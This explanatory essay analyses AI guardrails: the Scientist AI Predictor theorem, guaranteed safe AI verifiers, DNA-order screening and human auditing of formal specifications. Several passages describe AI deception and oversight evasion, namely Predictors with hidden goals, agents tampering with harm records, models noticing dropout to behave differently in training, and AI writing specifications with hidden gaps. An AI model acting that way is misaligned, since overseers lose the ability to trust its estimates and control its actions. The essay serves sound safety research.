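A guardrail of this kind would be useless if the Predictor had hidden goals and deliberately underestimated harm. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing nothing. At any point in training,

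P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar error before any training, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

The argument that R_shell is small relies on harms that take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to approve 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of comparable Predictors make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

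0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also expect C_bad to be small, because training that ignores consequences should not favour dangerous Predictors.

The proof is short because it assumes that a finite C_bad exists. The main question is whether C_bad and R_shell are both small, and nobody can calculate either. The paper suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

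The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which reflects what the training data imply rather than what is true. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor can miss it. The paper's argument also depends on a separate assumption that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would be safe over the whole period of use, not just at each release.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude several other dangers:

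- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- misuse by people;
- queries designed to fool the Predictor;
- interactions between several Predictors;
- agents that developers build around the Predictor.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

These exclusions are serious for a catastrophe blocker because a single wrong approval could let a dangerous DNA order through. That approval could be an honest mistake about unfamiliar biology, and a hostile agent could search for an order that triggers such a mistake. The theorem gives some reason to expect that the blocker won't scheme, but little reason to expect that it will catch a scheming agent.

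### Can the predictor know more than it reports?

A predictor can contain information about a danger that its answers leave out. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting such information out *eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem arises because training usually rewards a model for predicting what people observe or write. Suppose reviewers always classify a certain kind of DNA sequence as safe because they don't recognise the toxin it produces. A network might detect the toxin and still answer "safe", because that is what the reviewers would write.

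Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two theories, one in which the data show when harm has happened and another in which they show when someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of it can favour the true one.

If an agent tampers with the records, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. Suppose the true theory assigns a 1% probability to a false "no harm" entry, and the other theory assigns that entry 100%. A single such entry then divides the true theory's relative weight by 100. Before that entry, a blocker with a small enough α will very probably still count both theories as plausible. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the blocker can try to veto the first attempt, but it may not get another chance.

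The 2026 paper's main reply is contextualization, which requires the system to consider whether each claim in its training data is true. A single fact can explain thousands of statements and measurements, so the authors expect it to explain them better than a separate story for each speaker would. Another component, the Explainer, proposes the intermediate facts behind an answer in plain language, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

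Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words. Even then, they argue, hidden goals could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem makes unlikely. This argument doesn't help overseers judge a single order. A network could learn to recognise dangerous sequences from patterns that biologists have no words for, and overseers most need the warning in those cases.

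An early guardrail made from an existing language model would lack most of these protections. LawZero's researchers have also found that such models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. When the researchers switched off the activity at one sentence (called dropout) or added noise to it, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence perfectly. Developers use dropout during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained. Such a model might behave well in training and differently in use.

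### Approximating the answer

In the bandit experiment, software could work through all 1,024 theories. With 100 features instead of ten, there would be about 10^30 theories, and an exact calculation over every possible scientific theory is far out of reach. Scientist AI therefore trains a neural network to approximate the answer. According to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, finding the plausible theories, as the cautious rule requires, is much harder than estimating the weights alone.

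The 2025 and 2026 papers reply that more computing power makes the approximation more accurate and that the system can keep a safety margin or decline to answer when uncertain. The accuracy argument, though, concerns the queries the Predictor normally receives. With enough training, badly overconfident answers become rare among these queries, but an agent that searches for such answers can still find them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also list this as an open problem.

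The 2025 plan therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that developers would then have little reason to use the untrusted AI. It also uses its theorems to argue that a less capable filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt.

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, offers a partial answer. It separates a creative generator, which nobody has to trust, from a neutral estimator that evaluates the generator's proposals, and compares the two to someone who finds a proof and someone who checks it. The comparison is convincing for mathematics but weaker for a DNA order, because nobody knows how to write a short certificate that a new sequence is harmless, and predicting what the sequence does may be as hard as designing it.

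The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor and gives no finished algorithm for contextualization. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is testing the components one at a time at increasing scale, and that getting accurate answers about the effects of hypothetical predictions remains an open problem. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

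Even a working Predictor probably wouldn't be the only safeguard. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, and other software compares these estimates with fixed limits before the agent can install the patch. The paper adds controls that are partly independent of the Predictor, so that an error in its estimates doesn't automatically let the action through.

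## New technologies and effects through people

A world model can get every probability right and still miss a catastrophe if it has no variable for what goes wrong. Suppose the grid agent holds the frequency steady by charging and discharging millions of home batteries, and this wears the batteries until some catch fire. The toy model tracks only x, the deviation from the target frequency, so a correct proof that x stays below 0.5 hertz does not rule out the fires.

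Dalrymple and colleagues describe a sound world model as an abstraction that links each state of the real world to one or more states of the model. A quiet street and a street with burning batteries can have the same frequency. A model that tracks only frequency then represents both with the same state, so no specification written in the model's terms can tell them apart. Widening the range for x doesn't help, because x still describes only frequency. Keeping many models doesn't help either if they all lack a variable that distinguishes the two streets.

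The definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't rule this out, because the model only has to cover effects that matter to the specification, which here mentions only frequency. Someone has to think of fires and add them to the specification. Engineers can learn what to include for old equipment from past accidents, but new technologies have no such record. Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

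### A working blocker for DNA orders

DNA suppliers already screen for dangers that nobody can see by reading an order. The usual software compares the ordered sequence with a database and flags it if the closest match comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin. Staff then check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening doesn't need a model of the human body because people decided in advance which organisms and toxins are dangerous, and the software only measures how closely sequences match.

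Screening works well for known threats. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) compared six screening tools on 999 short sequences that NIST, the US standards institute, had selected as clear-cut cases. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of all the sequences correctly. A majority vote of the six tools classified every sequence correctly. Many of the errors came from disagreements about definitions. Of the 33 false alarms, 17 involved a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives.

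New designs are harder to detect. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening tools could not reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and they developed repairs that greatly improved detection. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality. In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four repaired tools on fragments of such sequences. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still calls for other approaches to be developed urgently.

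A miss rate of 3% would be far too high against an agent that could test designs in private. Screening is partly protected against such testing because an agent can place an order without a copy of the supplier's software, and a flagged order can bring in the police. Guaranteed safe AI lacks this protection because the agent needs a copy of the world model to write its proofs. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also aim to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

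The larger gap is that some orders are never screened. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes rules that the White House issued in November 2026, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy from suppliers that screen every order above a minimum length with software verified by NIST. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. This requirement is close to a strict verifier's default. But the rules don't cover privately funded buyers, and suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Monrad and colleagues hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, which could still leave nearly a fifth that don't.

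### From known sequences to known functions

*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that screening is supposed to rule out danger but in practice rules out only known threats and their close variants. It calls for software that predicts what a molecule does, regardless of what it resembles. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that an accurate oversight system based on prediction was not feasible.

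Abel and colleagues are more optimistic because working proteins are so rare. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 75 can take

20^75 ≈ 4 × 10^97

forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yet fewer than one in 100 billion may be able to perform even a simple task such as binding to a particular molecule. To do anything, most proteins have to fold into a stable shape and fit their target. These physical requirements leave patterns that AI models can learn, including for proteins that do not exist in nature.

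The software also only has to check whether it can confidently exclude one particular harmful function, rather than work out everything a protein does. If it can't exclude that function, it sends the order for review. Abel and colleagues would train a small model for each function, starting with toxins that toxicologists have studied for decades, followed by proteins that viruses use to enter cells. They would leave effects on the immune system until later, because these depend more on context and there is less data on them.

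This would be a big improvement, since an enormous number of sequences can share one function. But the tests would still cover only known functions, so a protein that harms people through an unlisted mechanism would pass them all. Testing for more functions would also cause more false alarms.

Assumptions about what is possible can also go out of date quickly. *ADAPT* notes that in April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. That September, researchers published the first viable genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. A world model that ruled out AI-designed viruses in April would have been wrong by September. Existing screening can detect the published genomes because they closely resemble natural ones.

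### People who might do anything

An agent can also cause harm through what it tells people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and point out that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours instead. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in the set, much as the drone's shield had to work however the second drone flew.

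Here a behaviour is a rule that determines how a person responds to every possible message, and to receiving none. If the specification limits harm compared with doing nothing, the blocker permits a message only if sending it adds no more than the permitted risk under every behaviour in the set.

If the set contains every conceivable human behaviour, then for any message it includes a person who causes a disaster only if they receive that exact message. For that person the message raises the risk from 0 to 1, so the blocker vetoes it. The blocker would therefore veto even a weather forecast or the words "good morning", and would allow only silence. The research agent could not report its results, since anything a person reads counts as a message. An absolute limit on harm would rule out even silence, because the set also includes people who cause a disaster whatever the agent does.

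The designers therefore have to leave some human behaviours out of the model, and each omission rests on an empirical claim about people. For example, they might assume that, whatever message the grid agent sends, the chance that its reader switches off a power station's protective equipment is at most one in 1,000. To support this with 95% confidence for a single message, they would need to show it to about 3,000 representative readers and find that none of them switched the equipment off.

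Persuasion research shows how far away such a claim is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Testing about 25 messages to the standard above would take that many people, and an agent can write 25 new ones in a minute. The study also found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. So a limit measured with one model may not hold after that model is trained further, even though the people haven't changed.

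The study measured average shifts in opinion, but a blocker needs a bound on what people do that holds for the most susceptible reader and the most effective message the agent can find. Nobody can ethically test messages that might lead to a catastrophe, so researchers would have to extrapolate from milder cases.

People also change with experience. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers who get used to autonomous cars may become more aggressive around them, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. Any restriction on behaviour would need regular retesting.

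Assumptions about what people *can* do are safer than assumptions about what they *will* do. If two operators have to act together to switch off the protective equipment, and the agent can reach only one of them, the model can allow for anything that operator could physically do. The safety claim then depends on locks and procedures, which engineers can inspect. This might work in a control room, but it won't work for an agent that talks to the public, because a large enough group of people can do nearly anything that humans can do.

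ARIA hopes that formal methods will eventually help with models of epidemics and the economy. It suggests that verification of such scientific models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking for consistency could make the models more useful to scientists, but a consistent model of a bank run can still be wrong about when depositors panic.

### Harm that no single action causes

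A verifier checks one agent against a model of everything else, and everything else includes other agents. In the toy grid, the proof assumed that outside disturbances never shift the frequency by more than 0.05 hertz a second. Suppose ten companies each run a trading agent on this grid, each with a proof that its own agent never shifts the frequency by more than 0.02 hertz a second. When the price of electricity jumps, all ten sell at once. Each agent stays within its guarantee, but together they shift the frequency by 0.2 hertz a second, and x passes the limit of 0.5 within four seconds even with the approved controller running.

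Risk limits have the same problem, because risks add up across agents just as they do across steps. Agents built on the same AI model are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, so their errors may not cancel out.

Engineers can combine separate proofs through *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each proof shows that one component stays within its limits as long as the others stay within theirs. If ordinary disturbances take up 0.03 of the 0.05 hertz, the ten agents share the remaining 0.02, so each may shift the frequency by only 0.002 hertz, a tenth of what it could before. ARIA's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers that combines stability proofs in this way.

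The promises must not be circular. If two agents each promise to behave as long as the other does, both can misbehave together without breaking a promise. The usual solution is for each agent to promise to stay within its limits at the next step if all the agents have done so up to now. If they all start within their limits, none can be the first to leave them.

Someone still has to divide the 0.02 hertz among the agents, and either make room for an eleventh or turn it away. Every agent also has to take part, because a single unverified agent that can shift the frequency by 0.1 hertz would exceed the whole allowance. A grid operator can refuse to connect such an agent, but nobody has comparable power over the internet or the world economy. Some advocates of provable safety want all AI systems to run eventually on one proven infrastructure, and expect the period before then to be the most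 dangerous. In 2026, ARIA judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted its focus to making society more resilient.

DNA orders that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Laird and colleagues note that US guidelines from 2023 encourage methods for detecting a sequence of concern that someone has split among several orders or suppliers. A supplier that sees only its own orders can't detect a sequence split among suppliers. Shared records would help. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include life scientists and former White House officials, calls for mandatory recordkeeping as well as screening.

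The slowest case may be the hardest to specify. ARIA asks how institutions can adopt this technology without people losing the means by which they now keep institutions roughly in line with human interests. Suppose that each time an organisation adopts an agent, people hand over one in 10,000 of the decisions they originally made, such as who gets a loan. Each handover is harmless and probably improves the service, but after 5,000 of them people make half as many decisions as before.

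A blocker could cap the total, but it would then veto handover number 5,001, which is no worse than the first. It would also need a measure of human influence. Counting decisions would not measure it well, because a few decisions matter more than all the rest, and an official who signs whatever an agent recommends would still be counted as the decision-maker.

### What caution would cost

One way to handle gaps in a model is to forbid whatever the model doesn't cover. For DNA, the blocker would veto every order unless the software could confidently rule out harmful functions. This would block many of the new enzymes, vaccines and gene therapies that people would want a research agent to find. It also conflicts with another goal of Monrad and colleagues, keeping DNA cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers. *The Case for Limiting "Sequences of Concern"* takes nearly the opposite position,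 that suppliers should flag only sequences with a demonstrated role in disease, because screening is costly. That policy is reasonable for a business with mostly honest customers, but a catastrophe blocker that followed it would not stop new harmful sequences.

A rule that forbids anything unfamiliar also works only when the software detects that something is unfamiliar. The plan that set fire to the batteries would have looked normal, because the model's only variable stayed in its usual range. A monitor that compares observations with the model would also miss the fires unless it measured something the model left out.

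Confining the agent to narrow outputs does better here. If the grid agent may send only charging commands that the battery's manufacturer has approved, it probably can't start the fires, even if the model's writers never thought of them. The manufacturer's limits reflect years of experience with batteries. But the agent then can't use the equipment in new ways, even when those would be safe and cheaper. A research agent could similarly be restricted to a catalogue of sequences with a long record of safe use, which would allow routine experiments but no new molecules.

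Confinement would also take away most of what makes language models useful, since explanations and advice can affect people in many ways. Even a very narrow channel can have important effects if the right people read its output. For example, an agent allowed to output only mathematical proofs could prove that a widely used cipher is easy to break.

Overseers can also approve the agent for only a short period at a time. This suits a power grid, where the frequency responds within seconds. It rules out projects whose steps make sense only over months or years, such as developing a drug or planning a new power line. The agent also has to avoid lasting effects, because a short horizon doesn't cover them. For example, people remember what they have read long after the period ends.

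Frequent renewal lets the overseers update their assumptions about how people behave. But if each renewal also resets the baseline for human influence, a slow decline in that influence will pass every renewal check.

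## Whether people can audit the specification and the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods but objects that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the safety problem elsewhere. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that developers would still have to convince him that their world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. He describes four levels that have to agree: the properties people want, the specification, the system that implements it, and reality. A proof connects the system to the specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification matches the properties they want and whether the system matches reality.

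Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that when developers write their assumptions down, people outside the company can read them, dispute them and correct them from one version to the next. Later systems can reuse the corrected version. Ammann contrasts this with training a model on a written constitution, where it isn't clear how the principles turn into behaviour.

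Threat modelling works well when there is a simple way to remove a danger, such as taking away a research agent's DNA ordering tool. But a list of threats doesn't show whether a particular order is dangerous when nobody can interpret it. A calculation can also find dangers that nobody listed, as the water tank's shield did. Moving the problem helps if it becomes smaller. For example, the proof about Signal's code is about 250 times as long as the part that people have to trust. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes people notice when they read that part.

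### How well people read formal rules

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson observed that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes her to explain why it matters whether people can check a specification.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand temporal logic. The project began when two of them heard a talk on robot planning whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. In the study, students and researchers who had used the logic before translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

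| Group | Wrong answers, logic to English | Wrong answers, English to logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G, which means "at every step from now on". Without it, the power grid rule G(−0.5 < x < 0.5) would limit the frequency only at the first step. In this logic, "A until B" means that A holds until B happens and that B does eventually happen, but about half of the 57 students missed the second part. They might read "the agent stays paused until an overseer approves" as allowing the agent to stay paused forever, when the formula requires that an overseer eventually approve.

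Auditors have a harder task than translators, because they must decide whether everything a rule permits is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on this task, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, along with a specification for each, 17 to 49 symbols long, that limited how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

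Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have been right about half the time. Participants did worst on specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, and got more of these wrong than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly judging a specification valid is the most dangerous kind of error for a catastrophe blocker, because it means approving a rule that permits disaster.

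Participants preferred an English version to the raw formula, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Hurley and colleagues ran a follow-up with 55 people, longer specifications and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw example routes before answering. They had to draw three permitted routes that won to call a specification valid, or one permitted route that lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes obeyed the specification. These two groups took about twice as long as the third group and were right 66% and 67% of the time, compared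 with 62% for the third, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is a sensible way to read a rule meant to restrain an untrustworthy agent.

Most participants in both studies were new to the task and had only a short introduction, so professional auditors would probably do better. Clearer notation can also help. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people answered 86% of questions correctly when the specification was organised in layers and 65% when it was in the standard form. But that study excluded people who scored badly.

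Familiar words can mislead even trained readers. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists reasoned less strictly when a formula mentioned real things. A catastrophe specification will contain many familiar words. A reader who sees a variable called "dangerous" may assume that it covers everything dangerous, but it covers only what its definition includes.

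### When an AI writes the rules

AI can help people write specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students succeeded more often and worked faster with an AI tool than without it. But their exercises came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, and the overseers of a research agent have no such tests.

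People would have to judge the AI's work themselves. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) studied this with 86 Python programmers. They saw short rules, written by older GPT models, stating what a function's output must satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct rules but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. Incomplete explanations made people less accurate than exact ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

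The incorrect rules in this study rejected some correct results. A missing condition is more dangerous in a blocker because it lets harmful actions through. The programmers tended to rate rules that caught more bugs as more complete, but the correlation was only 0.18.

Some errors also fool far more people than others. One incorrect rule got past 90% of the programmers who saw it. If three people check that rule independently, the chance that all three miss the error is

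0.9³ ≈ 0.73

For an error that 51% of people miss, which is the average in the study, the chance is about 0.13. Adding reviewers therefore helps least with the errors that are hardest to see.

Slow, expert review can work much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author checked 300 specification problems in Lean against their descriptions and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove one of the remaining 279 correct exposed another error. One faulty formula looked right, but Lean grouped its parts differently from how a person would, so the formula rejected every output. Overseers would soon notice a blocker with that fault because it would veto everything, but they might not notice a rule that permits too much until something went wrong.

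A world model suitable for judging a superhuman agent's plans may have far more than 300 parts. If an AI wrote one with 10,000 rules, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers did as well as the Python programmers, they would catch 49 of the errors and miss 51. They would also reject about 2,600 correct rules, which someone would have to separate from the real errors.

Designers can keep a model readable by simplifying it, and this doesn't always make it worse. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation. The hardest thing to model was how the soft rubber of the bat meets the ball, and modelling it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But a simpler model often makes the blocker veto more safe actions. As AI improves, it may also write specifications that are harder to read. Wang, Chen and colleagues found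 that stronger models wrote more complex specifications, and 42% of the well-formed ones from GPT-5.5 didn't fit the study's main categories.

The AI that writes the specification may also have aims of its own. To get a harmful plan past a verifier that works correctly, it could leave the kind of gap in the specification that reviewers rarely notice. Ammann therefore warns against fully automating the work and wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would ideally be able to audit the whole model. Such an audit would make tampering harder but limit the model to what experts can read. ARIA says its approach shouldn't require blind trust in AI, but it leaves open how much the benefits depend on AI systems being aligned and reliable.

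For some tasks, designers can reduce the agent's freedom to exploit a gap. Ammann suggests requiring the agent to prove both that its answer meets the specification and that no other answer does. The agent can then only give that answer or decline, so it can't pick a harmful option from many permitted ones. This suits a calculation with one right answer better than a research plan. It fails if the agent wrote the specification, because the agent could have written one that only its preferred answer meets.

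### Auditing without reading everything

People often recognise a bad outcome more easily than a bad formula, so software can show them examples of behaviour that a formula allows. Signal temporal logic, the notation used in the capture-the-flag studies, measures how close a behaviour comes to breaking a rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest using this measure to generate behaviours that only just pass. Such an example could show overseers that a rule covering only the power grid's frequency lets an agent disconnect a city.

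There is some evidence that examples help. TiCoder, which asks programmers about specific cases, greatly improved their judgements of AI-written code. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows. The team that wrote the paper's formulas about dangerous traffic situations found the tool useful for refining them, even though they have backgrounds in logic.

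Automated tests can also find faults that people overlook. Lahiri reports that they exposed three wrong quality labels and two inconsistent specifications, all of which human reviewers had missed.

Examples and tests can expose a bad rule, but they are less useful for finding a bad model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a DNA sequence is harmless, the example will show everyone staying healthy, and the overseer will approve the sequence.

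Comparing independently written world models can reveal some of these errors. Several systems could each write a world model, and people would examine only the points where the models differ. This works best if the systems make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found some sign of such differences between AI models and human experts. Out of 164 programming tasks, the AI models had validated specifications for 59 and the experts for 50, with limited overlap. Two AI models trained on similar data may share more mistakes. And when two world models differ about a DNA sequence, people may need an experiment to find out which is right.

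Experiments let people test a model they can't read. Scientists could ask it to predict how a harmless protein will behave, then make the protein to check. They can keep comparing predictions with observations after the agent starts work. Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But people can't release a possible pathogen to test the most important predictions. A hostile AI could write a model that is right about everything people can safely test and wrong about one deadly sequence.

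Auditors could also save time by reading only the parts that affect safety. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen rule for a whole software module can replace hundreds of rules for its individual functions. Auditors can safely skip part of a world model if the proof holds whatever that part does. For example, they could ignore a grid agent's price forecasts if the frequency stays within its limits at any price. They could skip much less in biology, because deciding that a process doesn't affect safety requires understanding the process.

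People can also audit a list instead of a model. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro says his proposal for safe DNA synthesisers relied on a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board could draw up. A verifier would only have to ensure that the machine made nothing else. But people have to judge each sequence before adding it to the list.

### ARIA's audit tools

ARIA's 2026 programme thesis says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams to build software for storing and checking formal models and for helping people work with them. The planned tools would help with several tasks:

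- turning people's requirements into formal specifications;
- finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions;
- inspecting sample runs and trying to break a model;
- tracing where each choice or change came from;
- detecting observations that contradict the model during operation.

The goal is for a small human team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. ARIA has chosen teams to build the interfaces, according to its *Funded projects*. The thesis, published in May 2026, describes what the interfaces should do but reports no results from them.

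ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme, with a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue. Reviews can show whether people find a tool useful, but they may not show whether it helps people find errors, since the Python programmers were confident even when they were wrong. A better test would be to plant errors in specifications and world models and count how many of them auditors find with and without the tools. Some of the errors should come from an AI that is trying to hide them.

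### Which actions become easier to judge

These designs help most with actions too large to review. Few overseers could read the whole C compiler that AI agents wrote, but a rule that the compiler may write files only to one folder is short enough to audit carefully. The verifier also needs models of the operating system and the processor, which engineers can audit once and reuse for many programs.

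Output that people can't read is a problem only when nobody has a good model of what it does. Most people can't read compiled programs or DNA sequences. Claude could still prove that compiled programs wouldn't crash, because engineers have documented what every processor instruction does. Biologists have no comparable documentation for new DNA sequences, so a blocker would have to rely on lists of known dangers or on predictions that people can only partly check.

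The designs help with indirect effects when those effects pass through well-understood machinery. A verifier can work out how a command to a power station will change the grid's frequency, and engineers can check the verifier's model against measurements. They can't do the same when a trading agent's plan is harmful only because of how other traders and their lenders respond. An overseer who can't predict those responses can't tell whether the model predicts them correctly.

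## Carrying out the veto in a real system

A verdict that an action is too dangerous prevents the action only if the surrounding system enforces it. The standard engineering design for this is called the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller does the work, a monitor checks whether it may continue, and a simple, verified controller takes over if it may not. The backup has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to perform as well as the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can propose any action, but its power to act depends on conditions that the monitor keeps checking.

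### One request on the power grid

Suppose the agent wants to run the toy power grid for the next hour:

1. The agent submits a controller with a proof that it is safe.
2. The gatekeeper checks the proof against the specification and the world model, then signs a permit for that controller.
3. The grid's equipment obeys only a controller with a valid permit.
4. While the controller runs, a monitor compares measurements with the model.
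5. If they disagree, or the permit expires, the backup takes over.

The permit has to identify the exact software that will run. ARIA points out that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to trust that it is about the system in front of them.

The monitor can detect trouble well before the frequency reaches its limit. The approved controller removed a fifth of the deviation x each second, and its proof assumed that outside disturbances never exceed 0.05 hertz. The monitor can calculate each disturbance from two measurements:

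w = next x − 0.8x

If x rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the disturbance was 0.12. The frequency is still far from its limit of 0.5, but the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Suppose the same shock arrives every second. Even if x starts at 0.3, the edge of the range in the proof, it takes five shocks to pass the limit, with x rising to 0.36, 0.41, 0.45, 0.48 and then just over 0.50. A stronger backup that removes three tenths of the deviation each second can hold the grid if it takes over before the fifth shock. That leaves about four seconds to switch to the backup, but there would be no time left if the monitor waited for x to reach 0.5.

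The backup needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions about the world. ARIA originally planned a backup that would perform worse but whose guarantees would hold in a wider variety of situations.

Some certificates are neural networks, which are hard to prove valid in every state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate during operation. It calculates a region containing every state the system could reach soon and verifies the certificate only there, without access to the controller. In a case study of a satellite rendezvous, it detected violations and kept the system safe with little extra computation. But a monitor that covers only the near future gives little warning, so it needs a fast backup.

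### When stopping is dangerous

The fallback for a DNA order is not to place it, but a moving car needs distance to stop. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres. If the backup takes half a second to gain control, the car travels another 15 metres. The gatekeeper therefore has to veto any action that would leave the car less than 90 metres from a stationary obstacle, even though a crash would still be up to three seconds away.

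The gatekeeper has to check both that an action is safe and that the backup could still rescue the system afterwards. A shield does the second check automatically, but a verifier that checks single proposals does it only if the specification requires it.

Another kind of fallback is to undo the action. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that propose repairs to a power network. One agent tests each action with a power-flow solver, which calculates the state of the network, and then applies the action to a simulated copy. Another checks that the plan fixed the problem without causing new ones elsewhere. If the plan made things worse or failed to help, the software restores the copy to its earlier state. This is a sensible filter, but engineers can't restore a real grid in the same way after a blackout. A plan that works in the simulation can also fail on the real grid if a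 power line comes down a minute later.

### Permits that expire

Short permits make verification easier because the verifier can start from a measurement and doesn't have to look far ahead. The verifier had to reject a controller that removed only a twentieth of the deviation each second, because steady disturbances could push x past 0.5 within 12 seconds. Suppose the agent asks to use that controller for just five seconds, starting with x at 0.1. If every disturbance is 0.05 in the same direction, x goes through these values:

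0.145, 0.188, 0.228, 0.267, 0.304

The grid stays within its limit, and the better controller can safely take over at the end. The verifier can therefore approve a controller for five seconds even if it could never approve that controller for an hour, and it needs only five lines of arithmetic instead of a barrier function.

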